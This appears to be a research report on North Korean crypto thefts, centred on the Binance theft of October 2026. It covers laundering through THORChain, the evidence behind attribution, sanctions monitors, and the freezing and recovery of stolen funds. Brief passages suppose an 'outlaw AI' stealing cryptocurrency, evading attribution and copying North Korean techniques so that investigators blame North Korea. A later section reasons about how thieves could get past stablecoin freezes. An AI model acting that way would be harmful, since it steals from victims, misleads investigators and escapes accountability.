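Blocking the listed addresses would have achieved little by itself. Elliptic later counted 27,000 wallets in the laundering, and the hackers could create more for free. The list also contained no addresses on the TRON blockchain, where the hackers were moving about $194 million out through bridges and swap services that weekend. To block them effectively, operators would have needed the kind of tracing software many exchanges have, which follows coins to each new address.

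Barraford's main defence is that 98% of THORChain's volume is legitimate. That may be true of its whole history, but the Binance figures make it unlikely for the month after a very large theft. If the $600 million or more that passed through THORChain in the four weeks after the theft was only 2% of its volume, the total was at least $30 billion, or over $1 billion a day. This is about three times the daily volume just after the Bitget theft, which was itself unusually high. Counting some coins more than once doesn't explain the gap, because repeat trips also add to the total volume.

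His claim that closing THORChain would "barely inconvenience" the thieves is better supported. Of the $194 million that left TRON, THORChain carried $44 million. Three competitors, Relay, Chainflip and Symbiosis, together carried $96 million in two days, or about $48 million a day. That is more than twice the average daily amount of Binance money that THORChain carried in November. Not all of these routes lead to bitcoin, and the services might charge more if thieves had fewer alternatives. The hackers already lost about 12% to fees and poor prices when they swapped their TRON coins through THORChain.

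The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would probably give THORChain less protection than Tornado Cash's pools, because THORChain's operators collect fees and can switch it off. But no court has applied that reasoning to a service with a hundred operators in many countries, and sanctions might persuade only the American ones to leave. Even if sanctions closed THORChain, governments would have to pressure its competitors at the same time to slow the thieves down much.

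## How do investigators know it was North Korea, and who keeps the record?

Investigators usually recognise a North Korean theft by following the stolen coins to wallets they already connect with earlier ones. If they were wrong about the Binance theft, TRM's total for North Korea would fall by half, and the country's record would be a much weaker guide to what one group of thieves can take. The evidence against North Korea is strong for the largest thefts, but outsiders can check only some of it, and much of that comes from companies that sell tracing.

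### The kinds of evidence

The stolen money is normally the first clue, because anyone can trace it on the public ledger. TRM Labs blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft on the day it happened. Its *TRM Links North Korea to Record $1.5 Billion Record Hack* (2025) cites "substantial overlaps" between the hackers' addresses and those from earlier North Korean thefts.

Malware takes longer to examine. Programmers reuse their own code, so malware from two break-ins may have the same author if it contains the same unusual code. The FBI used this argument in its 2018 complaint over the Bangladesh Bank theft to connect the Sony attack, several bank break-ins and WannaCry. The argument is weaker if the code has leaked or been on sale, since anyone could then have used it.

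Internet addresses can be very good or poor evidence of who carried out a hack. In 2023 the security firm Mandiant investigated a break-in at the software company JumpCloud by the group the FBI calls TraderTraitor. The hackers normally hid behind a virtual private network (VPN), which replaces a user's internet address with its own, but at least once they connected without it, from an address in Pyongyang. North Korea has only about a thousand internet addresses, and the state decides who may go online. According to Tom's Hardware, Bitget's chief executive cited addresses belonging to VPN services that North Korean groups had used before. This is weaker evidence, because such services can have many other customers.

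Working habits are the weakest evidence on their own. The fake job interview that Mint's *‘Absurd rhetoric and nothing new’* (2026) describes in the Binance case fits North Korea's usual approach, but the FBI has published detailed warnings about that approach, so anyone can copy it. Laundering habits are weak evidence too. TRM Labs called the handling of the KelpDAO money a "textbook TraderTraitor liquidation process" that relied on THORChain, but any thief who wanted to launder a lot of ether without an identity check might choose THORChain.

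Seized accounts are the best evidence that outsiders can read. For the 2018 complaint, the FBI obtained about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. Agents found that the attacks on Sony and Bangladesh Bank involved overlapping accounts and devices. They connected these to accounts that a programmer, Park Jin Hyok, had used while working for a North Korean front company in China. This identified a person and his employer, which tracing stolen coins cannot do.

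Secret intelligence could be even stronger evidence. The New York Times reported in 2015 that the US National Security Agency had broken into North Korean networks years before the Sony attack. An agency that can watch hackers at work doesn't need to infer who they are, but outsiders can't check what it saw.

Thieves and spies can also plant false clues. Malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, and some early analysis pointed to North Korea. The security firm Kaspersky then showed that somebody had forged part of the program to resemble North Korean malware. American officials said the hackers had also used North Korean internet addresses. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

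These methods work best on thieves who have stolen before. An outlaw AI would have no earlier thefts to connect with its first one, so investigators might not be able to identify the culprit. If the AI copied North Korea's well-documented techniques, investigators might wrongly blame North Korea.

### From the Binance money to Bitget

Chainalysis found that money from the Binance and Bitget thefts had mixed. Suppose that coins from both reached a single address. The argument from that address to North Korea has four steps:

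1. On 29 October 2026 coins left Binance's wallets without its permission, so the addresses that received them belonged to the thieves or their helpers.
2. Some of those coins passed through other addresses and swaps to the shared address.
3. Coins from the Bitget theft of 24 September reached the same address, so whoever holds its key can spend money from both thefts.
4. Elliptic and TRM connect the Bitget money with wallets from the Bybit and KelpDAO thefts, and the FBI blames North Korea for Bybit.

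Investigators can use the ledger to establish the first three steps almost beyond dispute, if the coins did not go through a mixer or a private exchange on the way. The ledger proves that one party came to control both sums, but not that this party carried out either theft.

An address that received coins from two thefts might belong to a service. An exchange's main wallet receives coins from thousands of strangers, so two thieves who use the same exchange may have nothing else in common. Tracers therefore look for a new address that has handled little except stolen money. The shared address might also belong to a broker who bought from two different sellers. This becomes more likely as time passes, so a link formed within hours of a theft is much stronger evidence than one formed after months of laundering.

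Money that left a known North Korean wallet and paid for a new attack is better evidence of North Korean involvement than stolen money that later arrived at one. Anyone can send coins to a known North Korean wallet, whether to frame North Korea or to confuse tracers, but only someone with the key can send coins out of it. TRM had evidence about the funding of the KelpDAO attack, but it traced the money for the Binance preparations only as far as the mixer Tornado Cash.

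The fourth step also relies on earlier judgments. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 98% chance that the same group robbed Binance and Bitget, a 95% chance that it also robbed Bybit, and a 97% chance that the FBI is right about Bybit. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 90%. A second trail would remove much of the remaining doubt if it led to North Korea without going through Bybit. If it also went through Bybit, a mistake there would undermine both trails.

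The real case has more evidence behind it than this one chain. The Block reported that Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM had all linked the Binance theft to earlier North Korean thefts before the FBI made a statement.

### Two days for Binance, five years for Upbit

| Theft | When it happened | First official attribution | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upbit | November 2019 | South Korean police, November 2024 | Five years |
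| Ronin | 23 March 2022 | FBI, 14 April 2022 | 22 days |
| Harmony | June 2022 | FBI, January 2023 | Seven months |
| DMM Bitcoin | 31 May 2024 | FBI and Japanese police, December 2024 | Nearly seven months |
| Bybit | 21 February 2025 | FBI, 26 February 2025 | Five days |
| Binance | 29 October 2026 | FBI, 31 October 2026 | Two days |

The FBI has reason to act quickly after a very large theft, because it wants exchanges and swap services to block the thieves before the money disperses. In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI lists 51 Ethereum addresses and asks companies to refuse transactions connected with them, but gives no evidence that North Korea was responsible. The Binance notice followed the same pattern with a longer list.

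The FBI probably relied mainly on the money trail, intelligence or both, because two days is too short for a full examination of Binance's computers. Binance published its first report three days after the FBI's statement. The hackers had also made an examination harder with a "self-destruct mechanism" that erased their tools and traces, according to *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to North Korea’s TraderTraitor* (Muncaster, 2026).

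Asked about the theft at a Halloween party, President Donald Trump did not fully endorse the finding. He said, "We don't know if it's North Korea", but added that investigators might still conclude that it was, according to Associated Press' *North Korea Denies Involvement in Binance Hack and Criticizes FBI Probe* (2026). He was trying to restart talks with Kim Jong Un at the time, so his caution may have had more to do with diplomacy than with the evidence.

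The FBI has been right before after publishing little evidence. It blamed North Korea for the Sony attack within a month, but some specialists doubted it, including the security firm Norse, which thought a former employee was involved. The 2018 complaint later supplied much of the missing evidence. One such case is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that an attribution made in two days is correct.

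### Weak and disputed attributions

The Coincheck theft shows how a doubtful attribution can spread. Group-IB reported in 2018 that North Korea had stolen $571 million in five thefts from Asian exchanges, more than 90% of it from Coincheck. United Nations experts published the same count and total in March 2019. Later writers could then cite the United Nations for a figure that depended on Group-IB's attribution of the Coincheck theft.

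Smaller thefts are harder to judge because they attract less scrutiny. Elliptic warns, according to Red Hot Cyber, that some thefts only partly match North Korea's habits and that others may go unreported. It still linked more than 30 incidents to North Korea in 2025 besides those it named, but it gave no list of them, so nobody outside the company can check them.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) uses a stricter rule, counting only thefts that its member governments attribute to North Korea with a high degree of certainty, and it warns that the true total may be higher. It counted $1.65 billion for January to September 2025. Elliptic had counted more than $2 billion by early October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bybit Theft Drives Record-Breaking $2bn Haul for North Korea* (2025). Most of the difference probably comes from thefts that Elliptic was willing to attribute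 to North Korea and the governments were not.

TRM attributed the Drift theft to a North Korean group other than TraderTraitor but had not determined which one, according to The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026). Uncertainty about which group was responsible hardly affects the national total.

### Companies that trace and sell tracing

Chainalysis helps governments seize criminal money and helps cryptocurrency companies comply with the law, according to Fortune (2025). TRM's page on the Bybit theft includes an inquiry form for its investigation services. Quickly and confidently attributing a theft to a famous enemy is good advertising for such companies. The victim may also welcome the attribution, because being robbed by a government's hackers is less embarrassing than being robbed by amateurs.

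The companies also have reasons to be careful. Their customers freeze accounts based on their labels, and competitors can check their public claims against the same ledger. TRM appears to leave Coincheck and KuCoin out of its North Korean total, although including them would have made the threat look bigger.

Agreement between the companies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they work from the same ledger and may adopt each other's labels for addresses. Cyprus Mail's *North Korea denies $6bn Binance hack, accuses US of hostility* (2026) reports that Elliptic put North Korea's 2026 thefts at $7.6 billion, which is within 3% of TRM's figure. But the Binance theft makes up most of both totals. Without it, Elliptic's total is about $1.2 billion and TRM's is about $1 billion, a difference of more than 10%.

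Governments don't provide a fully separate check either, since they buy the companies' software. Chainalysis and Mandiant also contributed directly to the MSMT's report.

Courts have tested the tracing software in only a few cases. Before the Bitcoin Fog trial, a Chainalysis investigator testified that she knew of no scientific evidence that the company's software was accurate. The courts accepted the tracing evidence anyway, but they were deciding who ran a mixer. No defendant has contested the evidence that North Korea robbed Bybit or Binance.

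### Charges without arrests

American prosecutors have named three of the hackers. In September 2018 they made public a criminal complaint charging Park over the Sony, Bangladesh Bank and WannaCry attacks. An indictment made public in February 2021 added Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il, and accused the three of conspiring to steal or extort more than $1.3 billion from banks and companies. The alleged thefts included $75 million from a Slovenian cryptocurrency company in December 2017, so attributing that theft took more than three years.

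None of the three is publicly known to have been arrested. According to the indictment, they sometimes worked from China and Russia, but neither country has handed them over, and North Korea has no extradition treaty with the United States. Police have had more success with helpers abroad, such as Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian-American who laundered money for the hackers and was sentenced in 2021 to more than eleven years in prison.

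The hackers have not been arrested or tried, so no defence lawyer has questioned the FBI's witnesses or examined its evidence. A grand jury approved the 2021 charges after hearing only from prosecutors, and it needed only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The charges do commit the government to names, dates and accounts that others can check, which the two-day and five-day notices did not.

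### Pyongyang's denials

North Korea answered the 2018 complaint by saying that Park did not exist. In May 2026, its Foreign Ministry dismissed TRM's figures as "absurd slander" and mocked the United States for calling itself the "world's greatest victim" even though it had the most advanced cyber capabilities, according to Roy's *North Korea denies TRM Labs data tying it to major crypto hacks*.

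The Binance accusation drew a higher-level reply, from Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister and a senior party official. In a statement published by state media on 3 November, she called the FBI's claim "absurd rhetoric". It was the first time she had personally answered an accusation of cybercrime, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kim Yo-jong rejects U.S. hacking allegations but leaves door open to dialogue*. She also tried to turn the accusation against Washington by pointing to its plan to keep confiscated cryptocurrency as a national reserve.

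Analysts in Seoul told Reuters that the unusually quick response probably reflected fear of tighter financial measures. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification saw it mainly as a message about relations with Washington, because Kim said there were "issues to reconsider" but threatened no retaliation.

These denials are weak evidence because a government would deny the theft whether or not it was guilty. Kim offered no other suspect and did not dispute any particular address or transfer.

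### The United Nations Panel of Experts

The Security Council created a Panel of Experts in June 2009 through Resolution 1874, after North Korea's second nuclear test. The Panel started with seven experts and later had eight, including nationals of all five permanent members of the Council. They advised the Council's sanctions committee, wrote to governments and companies, travelled to inspect evidence, and normally reported twice a year. The sanctions required governments to cooperate, but the Panel could not search a building or force anybody to answer.

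A Chinese and a Russian expert took part in the panel's work, which gave its findings unusual authority but also gave their governments ways to interfere. In 2018 Russia held up a report until the experts changed it, and the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, objected that the report was no longer independent.

The Panel became an important public source on cyber theft. In 2019 it was investigating at least 35 attacks on banks and exchanges in 17 countries. By March 2024 its list had grown to 58 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies since 2017, worth about $3 billion. The word "suspected" matters because the experts often relied on information from member governments or tracing companies.

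Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate on 28 March 2024. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted for renewal and China abstained. Russia had wanted the sanctions to expire unless the Council renewed them. Western governments said Russia was hiding its purchases of North Korean weapons. The Panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions remain in force because lifting them would require a Council vote, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

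### The eleven governments that took over

The MSMT began work in October 2024. Its members describe it as filling the gap left by Russia's veto, according to a statement printed in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026). They still want the Security Council to bring back the Panel.

| | UN Panel of Experts | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Security Council resolution | Agreement among eleven governments |
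| Members | Experts from eight countries, including China and Russia | The United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand |
| Information | Requests to any UN member, company reports, inspections | Members' own information, companies, public sources |
| Duty on other countries to help | Yes, though many ignored requests | None |
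| Russian and Chinese influence | Could delay reports, and Russia ended the mandate | None |

Pyongyang attacks the team's legal standing as well as its findings. In January 2026 North Korea's mission to the United Nations said the MSMT had no place in the UN system, according to tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. In September it called the team a "ghost group", according to Hou (2026), *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*. The MSMT is indeed not a UN body, but that has no bearing on whether its cyber report is accurate. The team presented the report to UN members at a side event that its own governments had organised, according to UN Web TV's *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) 2nd Report Rollout Event*.

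The October 2025 report on cyber theft and IT workers is more detailed than it probably would have been if Russia and China had needed to approve it. It names brokers and companies, and says that North Korea used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money. But all eleven MSMT members are American allies or close partners, and readers often cannot tell where a claim comes from. For example, the report ranks North Korea's hackers close to those of China and Russia, and the footnote cites only "MSMT Participating State information".

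The team has since given the countries it accuses more of a chance to respond. It notified 35 governments before publishing MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) in September, and printed their replies only when it thought they contained new and substantive information. North Korea accused the team of fabricating the report, according to Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026).

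That report deals with overseas labour, so the MSMT's published list of cryptocurrency thefts still ends in September 2025. The public record of the thefts from Drift, KelpDAO, Bitget and Binance consists of a short FBI notice about Binance, the victims' own statements, and the work of the tracing companies.

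## How much of the stolen money has been frozen or recovered?

By 20 November 2026, companies and governments had frozen about $2.85 billion of the money stolen from Binance, according to Elliptic figures reported by The Block. That was 44% of what Elliptic says the hackers took, but less than 1% had been returned to Binance by early December. Companies froze only about 4% of the money stolen from Bybit. The main reason is that more than half of the Binance haul was in stablecoins, while almost everything Bybit lost was ether or tokens that represent it. How much an outlaw AI could keep would therefore depend partly on which coins it stole.

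A freeze alone doesn't repay the victim. Seizure puts an asset under official control by court order, and forfeiture makes the government its owner. The victim then has to get it back from the government.

### Who can stop the money?

The issuer of a stablecoin can act fastest. The token's contract checks a list of blocked addresses before every transfer. To freeze stolen tokens, the issuer sends a transaction that adds the thief's address to the list. The thief can still spend any ether at that address but can't move the stablecoin.

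Tether, unlike some other issuers, can destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to the owner. It says it has frozen over 7 billion USDT and returned about 1.2 billion to owners and law enforcement this way, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). That is about 17%, which probably understates a theft victim's chances because the total includes the recent Binance freeze and nearly $550 million linked to Iran that had no theft victim to return it to.

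An exchange can block a customer's account just as quickly, but only if the thieves bring their coins there and the exchange recognises the coins as stolen. Bloomberg's *Binance Recovers Stolen, Disguised Crypto Loot From Mega Hack* reports that Binance found $5.8 million of the Ronin money in 86 accounts about a month after the theft. Tracers had followed it there through the mixer Tornado Cash. The Harmony thieves left much of their money untouched for months. The Record's *Binance, Huobi freeze some cryptocurrency stolen in $100 million Harmony hack* reports that when some of it reached Binance and Huobi in early 2023, Elliptic alerted the exchanges and they froze $1.4 million.

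Some smaller blockchains have a committee that can intervene. Arbitrum, which runs on top of Ethereum, has a twelve-member Security Council that can make emergency changes if nine members agree. It can use this power to take coins from any user, not only thieves. After the KelpDAO theft, the council altered a bridge contract to put about $70 million, roughly a quarter of the stolen money, out of the thieves' reach. Value The Markets' *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million After Hack by Lazarus Group* describes this as unprecedented for a network of this type.

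Bybit offered a reward of 10% of any money recovered, split equally between whoever froze it and whoever traced it. Two months later, Ben Zhou said the company had received 5,443 reports, only 70 of them valid. Companies had frozen about $43 million, or 3% of the stolen money, soon after the theft, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). In April, Zhou put the frozen share at 3.84%. The bounty helped people find the money, but nobody could freeze the part held as ether.

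### How do American forfeiture cases work?

American prosecutors usually rely on civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the property itself. It doesn't require an arrest, so they can use it even when the hackers are out of reach. Prosecutors must show that the money more likely than not came from a crime. Anyone who claims to own the money can contest the case, though a North Korean hacker can hardly appear in an American court to do so. If nobody contests it, the judge can award the money to the government by default.

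*United States uses civil asset forfeiture to recover nearly $1.7M for victims*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia, describes how prosecutors in an ordinary fraud case cleared the title to two batches of stablecoins from an investment scam and then began returning them to the victim.

The cases against North Korea before the Binance theft involved small sums. In October 2024 prosecutors sued for about $2.7 million from thefts at the exchange Deribit and the gambling site Stake.com. Vardai's *DOJ moves to seize $1.2B from Binance hack, disrupts FaceStealer scam* describes a larger action in November 2025, which targeted about $15 million linked to the hackers. TraderTraitor had stolen almost a hundred times as much from Bybit earlier that year.

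North Korean IT workers have also lost little to seizures. In May 2023 Binance said it had helped the American authorities seize $4.4 million. KBS World's *Binance hỗ trợ Bộ Tài chính Mỹ tịch thu 4,4 triệu USD* links the seizure to new sanctions on a North Korean technology company and others. In June 2025 the Justice Department filed a complaint for another $7.74 million, about two years after it first restrained the money. By the MSMT's estimates, the workers earn $7.74 million in four to eight days.

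### The record for six thefts

| Theft | Stolen | Frozen, seized or recovered | Share | Date of figure | Known to have gone back to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuCoin, September 2020 | $285 million | $239 million | 84% | February 2021 | Up to $239 million |
| Ronin, March 2022 | $620 million | $36 million to $42 million | 6–7% | February 2023 | About $6 million |
| Harmony, June 2022 | $100 million | About $4 million | 4% | February 2023 | Not known |
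| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.46 billion | About $56 million | 4% | April 2025 | Perhaps $43 million |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292 million | About $70 million | 24% | April 2026 | Not known |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion | 44% | 20 November 2026 | $28 million by 2 December |

KuCoin's recovery was by far the most successful, though North Korea is only a suspect in that theft. Its chief executive, Johnny Lyu, said that token projects and other partners had helped it recover $222 million and that police and security firms had helped it recover another $17 million. Many of the stolen coins were tokens issued by small companies, and several of these companies made the thief's tokens worthless by replacing them with new ones. An issuer with control over its token can do this even if the token isn't pegged to the dollar.

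The Ronin figure combines the $5.8 million at Binance with other recoveries. In September 2022, Chainalysis announced that it had helped seize more than $30 million, which may include some of the Binance money. The $30 million was 5% of the stolen cryptocurrency's value at the time of the theft, but Chainalysis described it as about 10% because prices had since fallen sharply. Norwegian police seized about $5.8 million more in February 2023 and later returned it to Sky Mavis.

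For Harmony, the total includes 124 bitcoin, worth about $2.6 million, that Binance's founder said exchanges had recovered in January 2023.

### The freezes after the Binance theft

Based on TRM's account, Novaknown gives these times for the main freezes, counted from the largest Ethereum transaction at 20:24 UTC:

| Who acted | What they stopped | Time (UTC) | Minutes after the main transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
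| Tether | 971.1 million USDT | 21:01 | 37 |
| Circle | 823 million USDC | 21:04 | 40 |
| Ripple | 40.5 million RLUSD, its dollar stablecoin | 22:01 | 97 |
| World Liberty Financial | 27.8 million USD1, also a dollar stablecoin | 22:10 | 106 |
| Arbitrum's Security Council | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, worth about $30 million | 00:08 | 224 |

Tether says it acted within 30 minutes of the incident, but according to TRM's timeline, Tether's first large freeze came almost an hour after coins began leaving Binance. Tether may be counting from when it learned of the theft.

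It also froze tokens at other addresses. On the TRON blockchain it froze 378.7 million USDT, about 60% of what the hackers had taken there, according to The Block.

Estimates of the total frozen rose from $2.54 billion on the night of the theft to $2.7 billion an hour later and $2.85 billion in the first week of November. The total is better established than each company's share. TRM initially counted about $1.77 billion frozen by Tether, while Tether's chief executive said it had frozen more than $1.57 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. For Circle, TRM counted about $825 million, but prosecutors later listed about $1.17 billion. Adding Tether's own figure, the prosecutors' figure for Circle and the smaller freezes gives $2.84 billion, almost exactly Elliptic's total.

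The hackers' remaining coins have since lost value, unlike the frozen stablecoins. By 20 November, wallets linked to the theft still held $2.35 billion, $500 million less than the amount frozen. Two weeks earlier, about $470 million of the original value was already neither frozen nor in those wallets. According to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026), price changes, cashing out or both could explain the gap.

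### Why was the share so much higher than for Bybit?

Companies freeze roughly *f* × *s* of the stolen money, where *f* is the fraction that someone has the power to freeze and *s* is the fraction of that freezable money that they freeze in time.

In the Binance case, about $2.82 billion of the frozen money was in stablecoins. Another $670 million or so in stablecoins was not frozen: the hackers sold 325 million USDT for ether on Ethereum, used 60 million as collateral for a loan, sold 48 million RLUSD and kept about 234 million USDT on TRON out of Tether's reach. Freezable tokens therefore made up around $3.5 billion, or about 54%, of the haul (*f*), and about 81% of those tokens were frozen (*s*). Multiplying *f* by *s* gives the share of the haul that was frozen as stablecoins, about 44%. This is an estimate, since it leaves out other sales and assumes that the frozen stablecoins were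 already stablecoins when they left Binance.

At Bybit, *f* was probably only a few per cent. Nearly all of the money frozen in the first days seems to have been 15,000 units of cmETH, a token that represents ether. Holders had to wait several hours to exchange cmETH for ether, which gave the issuer time to take it back. No one could have frozen the ordinary ether that made up most of the stolen money, however quickly they responded.

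Novaknown concludes that the kind of coins made the difference, not a better response. That is mostly right, but speed still matters when a thief holds stablecoins. Ripple acted an hour after Tether and Circle, and by then the hackers had sold more than half of their RLUSD. If every issuer had been that slow, the frozen share could have been far lower.

### From a freeze to a repayment

Binance had finished replacing its customers' coins by 12 November, according to The Block's *DOJ moves to seize $1.2 billion from Binance hack* (2026), so any money recovered should reduce the company's loss.

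On the same day, the Justice Department announced that it had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the $2.7 billion that officials then counted as frozen. The order did not return any money to Binance, although a CBS News headline described the $1.2 billion as recovered.

On 23 November prosecutors filed a complaint to forfeit about $1.17 billion in USDC. Coin Insider's *U.S. Justice Department Seeks Forfeiture of Over $1.1 Billion in Binance Hack* reports the tokens were at 36 addresses across 18 blockchains. Circle can block these addresses but says it cannot move the tokens out. It has agreed to issue the government the same amount of new USDC if the court orders forfeiture, according to The Block's *DOJ seeks $1.17 billion in USDC tied to Binance hack* (2026). Binance would still have to wait for the government to pass the money on.

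The department also said that American authorities had helped freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion since the theft, according to Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*. That total includes money that was frozen or seized but not returned, so it doesn't measure how much victims have recovered.

In mid-November, Binance itself also obtained a worldwide freezing order against the unknown thieves from a court in Abu Dhabi, where Binance is regulated. The order covers up to $6.5 billion. Coin Insider's *Abu Dhabi Court Grants Binance $6.5 Billion Worldwide Freezing Order* reports that the proceedings also involve 18 cryptocurrency companies, none of them accused of wrongdoing. Binance is dealing with Tether separately.

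North Korean hackers will probably ignore the Abu Dhabi court's freezing order, but companies that hold frozen coins need legal protection before they give the coins to someone else. The order is meant to provide that protection, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026). It also lists about 26,000 addresses, and Binance can keep updating the list as the money moves.

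The first repayment came 33 days after the theft. On 1 December an administrator of the USD1 contract moved about $27.82 million in frozen tokens out of the hackers' wallet without their signature, according to Coin Insider's *$27.82 Million in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves*. Jeong reports in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* that Binance confirmed on 2 December that it had received the money from BitGo, the company that issues USD1. It isn't clear whether the Abu Dhabi court had approved this transfer.

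The German financial site aktiencheck.de says Binance had already recovered $32 million by 20 November. That conflicts with Binance's description of the December payment as the beginning of its recovery. The earlier figure may refer to the roughly $30 million that Arbitrum's council took from the hackers, which Binance had not necessarily received.

### Will thieves avoid tokens that can be frozen?

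Thieves gain little by leaving stablecoins behind, since taking them usually costs almost nothing extra. They have a much stronger reason to swap them sooner, before the issuer can freeze them. The Binance hackers got ether worth only about $285 million for their 325 million USDT, a loss of 12%. If there was an 81% chance that Tether would otherwise have frozen the tokens, swapping them even at a loss of 80% would have left the hackers with more money on average.

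The hackers were probably limited by how much the market could absorb. In the simple pool described earlier, a 12% loss on a $325 million sale implies that the pool held about $2.3 billion. Selling all $3.5 billion of the freezable tokens into that pool at once would have lost 60% of their value, leaving the hackers with about $1.4 billion, more than twice what they kept out of the issuers' reach. This is only a rough guide, because the real market was a collection of trading firms and pools with no fixed size. But it suggests that a better-prepared thief could have kept hundreds of millions of dollars more.

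Thieves can also avoid a freeze by borrowing against stolen tokens. The hackers deposited 60 million USDT with the lending program Aave and borrowed about 19,760 ether, worth roughly $46 million. They could keep the ether and leave Aave with the stolen USDT. Aave then froze the affected markets to prevent more such loans.

Issuers could freeze tokens faster, perhaps automatically when an exchange raises an alarm. Tether and Circle took about 40 minutes even for the largest theft on record. But a false alarm would lock up an innocent customer's money, and no issuer can act before somebody notices the theft.

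Thieves can also choose targets that hold mostly ether or bitcoin, as Bybit's cold wallet did. They would find it harder to avoid stablecoins completely as long as North Korea's brokers want to be paid in USDT.

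## How much reaches the state, and what does it buy?

North Korea will probably never spend most of the $6.43 billion that Elliptic says its hackers took from Binance. After freezes, price falls and laundering costs, it might keep between $1.9 billion and $2.8 billion, and it had turned very little of that into cash by late November 2026. Even so, the lower figure is more than half of what the country seems to have earned in foreign currency from all sources in 2024. What the money buys is harder to establish. American indictments describe purchases of a helicopter, communications equipment and tobacco, but no public record traces coins from a particular theft to a particular weapon.

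### Why the totals differ

Estimates of everything North Korea has stolen range from about $1 billion to $13.5 billion, mostly because they stop at different dates.

| Who made the estimate | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's spy agency | Five years to December 2022 | About $1.1 billion |
| UN Panel of Experts | 2017 to 2023 | About $3 billion |
| TRM Labs | Six years to the end of 2023 | Almost $3 billion |
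| Chainalysis | To early December 2025 | At least $6.75 billion |
| TRM Labs | 2017 to October 2026 | $12.8 billion |
| Michael Barnhart of DTEX | To October 2026 | At least $13.5 billion |

The South Korean figure doesn't match the others, and is only about half the sum of TRM's yearly figures up to 2022. WUWM's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) reports that the agency attributed more than half of its total to 2022. The Ronin and Harmony thefts, both in that year, come to $720 million, so the South Korean total leaves less than $400 million for all other thefts in five years. The agency may have counted only the thefts it was surest of, but WUWM doesn't explain how the agency reached its figure.

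The UN Panel's and TRM's totals agree much more closely. TRM's total of almost $3 billion appeared in cryptonewz's *North Korea Was Responsible for Over $600M in Crypto Thefts Last Year* (2024), two months before the Panel published its own. However, the Panel got some of its information from tracing companies, so its total is not really an independent estimate.

Chainalysis calls its $6.75 billion estimate a lower bound, according to The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked Hackers Steal $2.02 Billion in 2025, Leading Global Crypto Theft* (2025). TRM's figures imply about $5.4 billion for the same period, $1.35 billion less. Chainalysis counted roughly $600 million more than TRM for 2024 and $300 million more for 2025, so the remaining $450 million or so must come from earlier years. The KuCoin theft could explain more than half of that remainder, since Chainalysis attributed it to North Korea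 and TRM apparently did not.

Barnhart's figure appears to add $6.3 billion for Binance and $387 million for Bitget to Chainalysis's $6.75 billion, which The Straits Times reports just before his figure. The total is $13.44 billion. If he calculated it this way, he left out the thefts from Drift and KelpDAO earlier in 2026, which would bring the total to about $14 billion, though he did call his figure a minimum.

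The choice of pricing date explains little of the gap between the companies' totals, because they generally value coins at about the time of the theft. It matters more for estimating what North Korea has. The 4,500 bitcoin stolen from DMM Bitcoin count as $308 million in these totals, but would have been worth about $277 million in late November 2026.

### From $6.43 billion to what North Korea can spend

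Elliptic's figures are the easiest to work from because it has published estimates of both the amount stolen and the amount frozen. Subtracting the $2.85 billion frozen from the amount stolen leaves $3.58 billion. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) gives a total of over $2.9 billion, but this probably covers the same money, so it should not be subtracted as well.

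Falling prices reduced the value of the haul further. By mid-November the hackers had gathered 602,402 ether and still held the 18,270 bitcoin they took directly from Binance. At the time of the theft, ether was worth about $2,230 and bitcoin about $80,500. Infobae's *Hackers norcoreanos usan plataformas cripto poco conocidas para lavar parte* (2026) gives Elliptic's later values, which imply prices of about $1,700 and $61,450. Both coins had lost about 24%, which cut the value of these holdings from $2.81 billion to $2.15 billion.

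The theft probably caused part of that fall. Bitcoin dropped 4% to $77,465 as the news spread, according to DNA India's *North Korea's TraderTraitor behind USD 6.3 billion Binance hack*. That drop alone cut the stolen bitcoin's value by about $55 million.

The other $770 million or so of unfrozen money is harder to value. It includes XRP, Solana coins, stablecoins and smaller tokens, and some of it was lost in hurried swaps. The high estimate below assumes it kept its value, and the low one assumes it fell as much as ether and bitcoin did.

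Laundering costs are the weakest part of the calculation, because no reliable public figure exists for what brokers charge North Korea. The table uses an assumed total of 5% to 30% for swaps, mixing and brokers. The hackers accepted a loss of about 12% on some early swaps, before any broker took a share.

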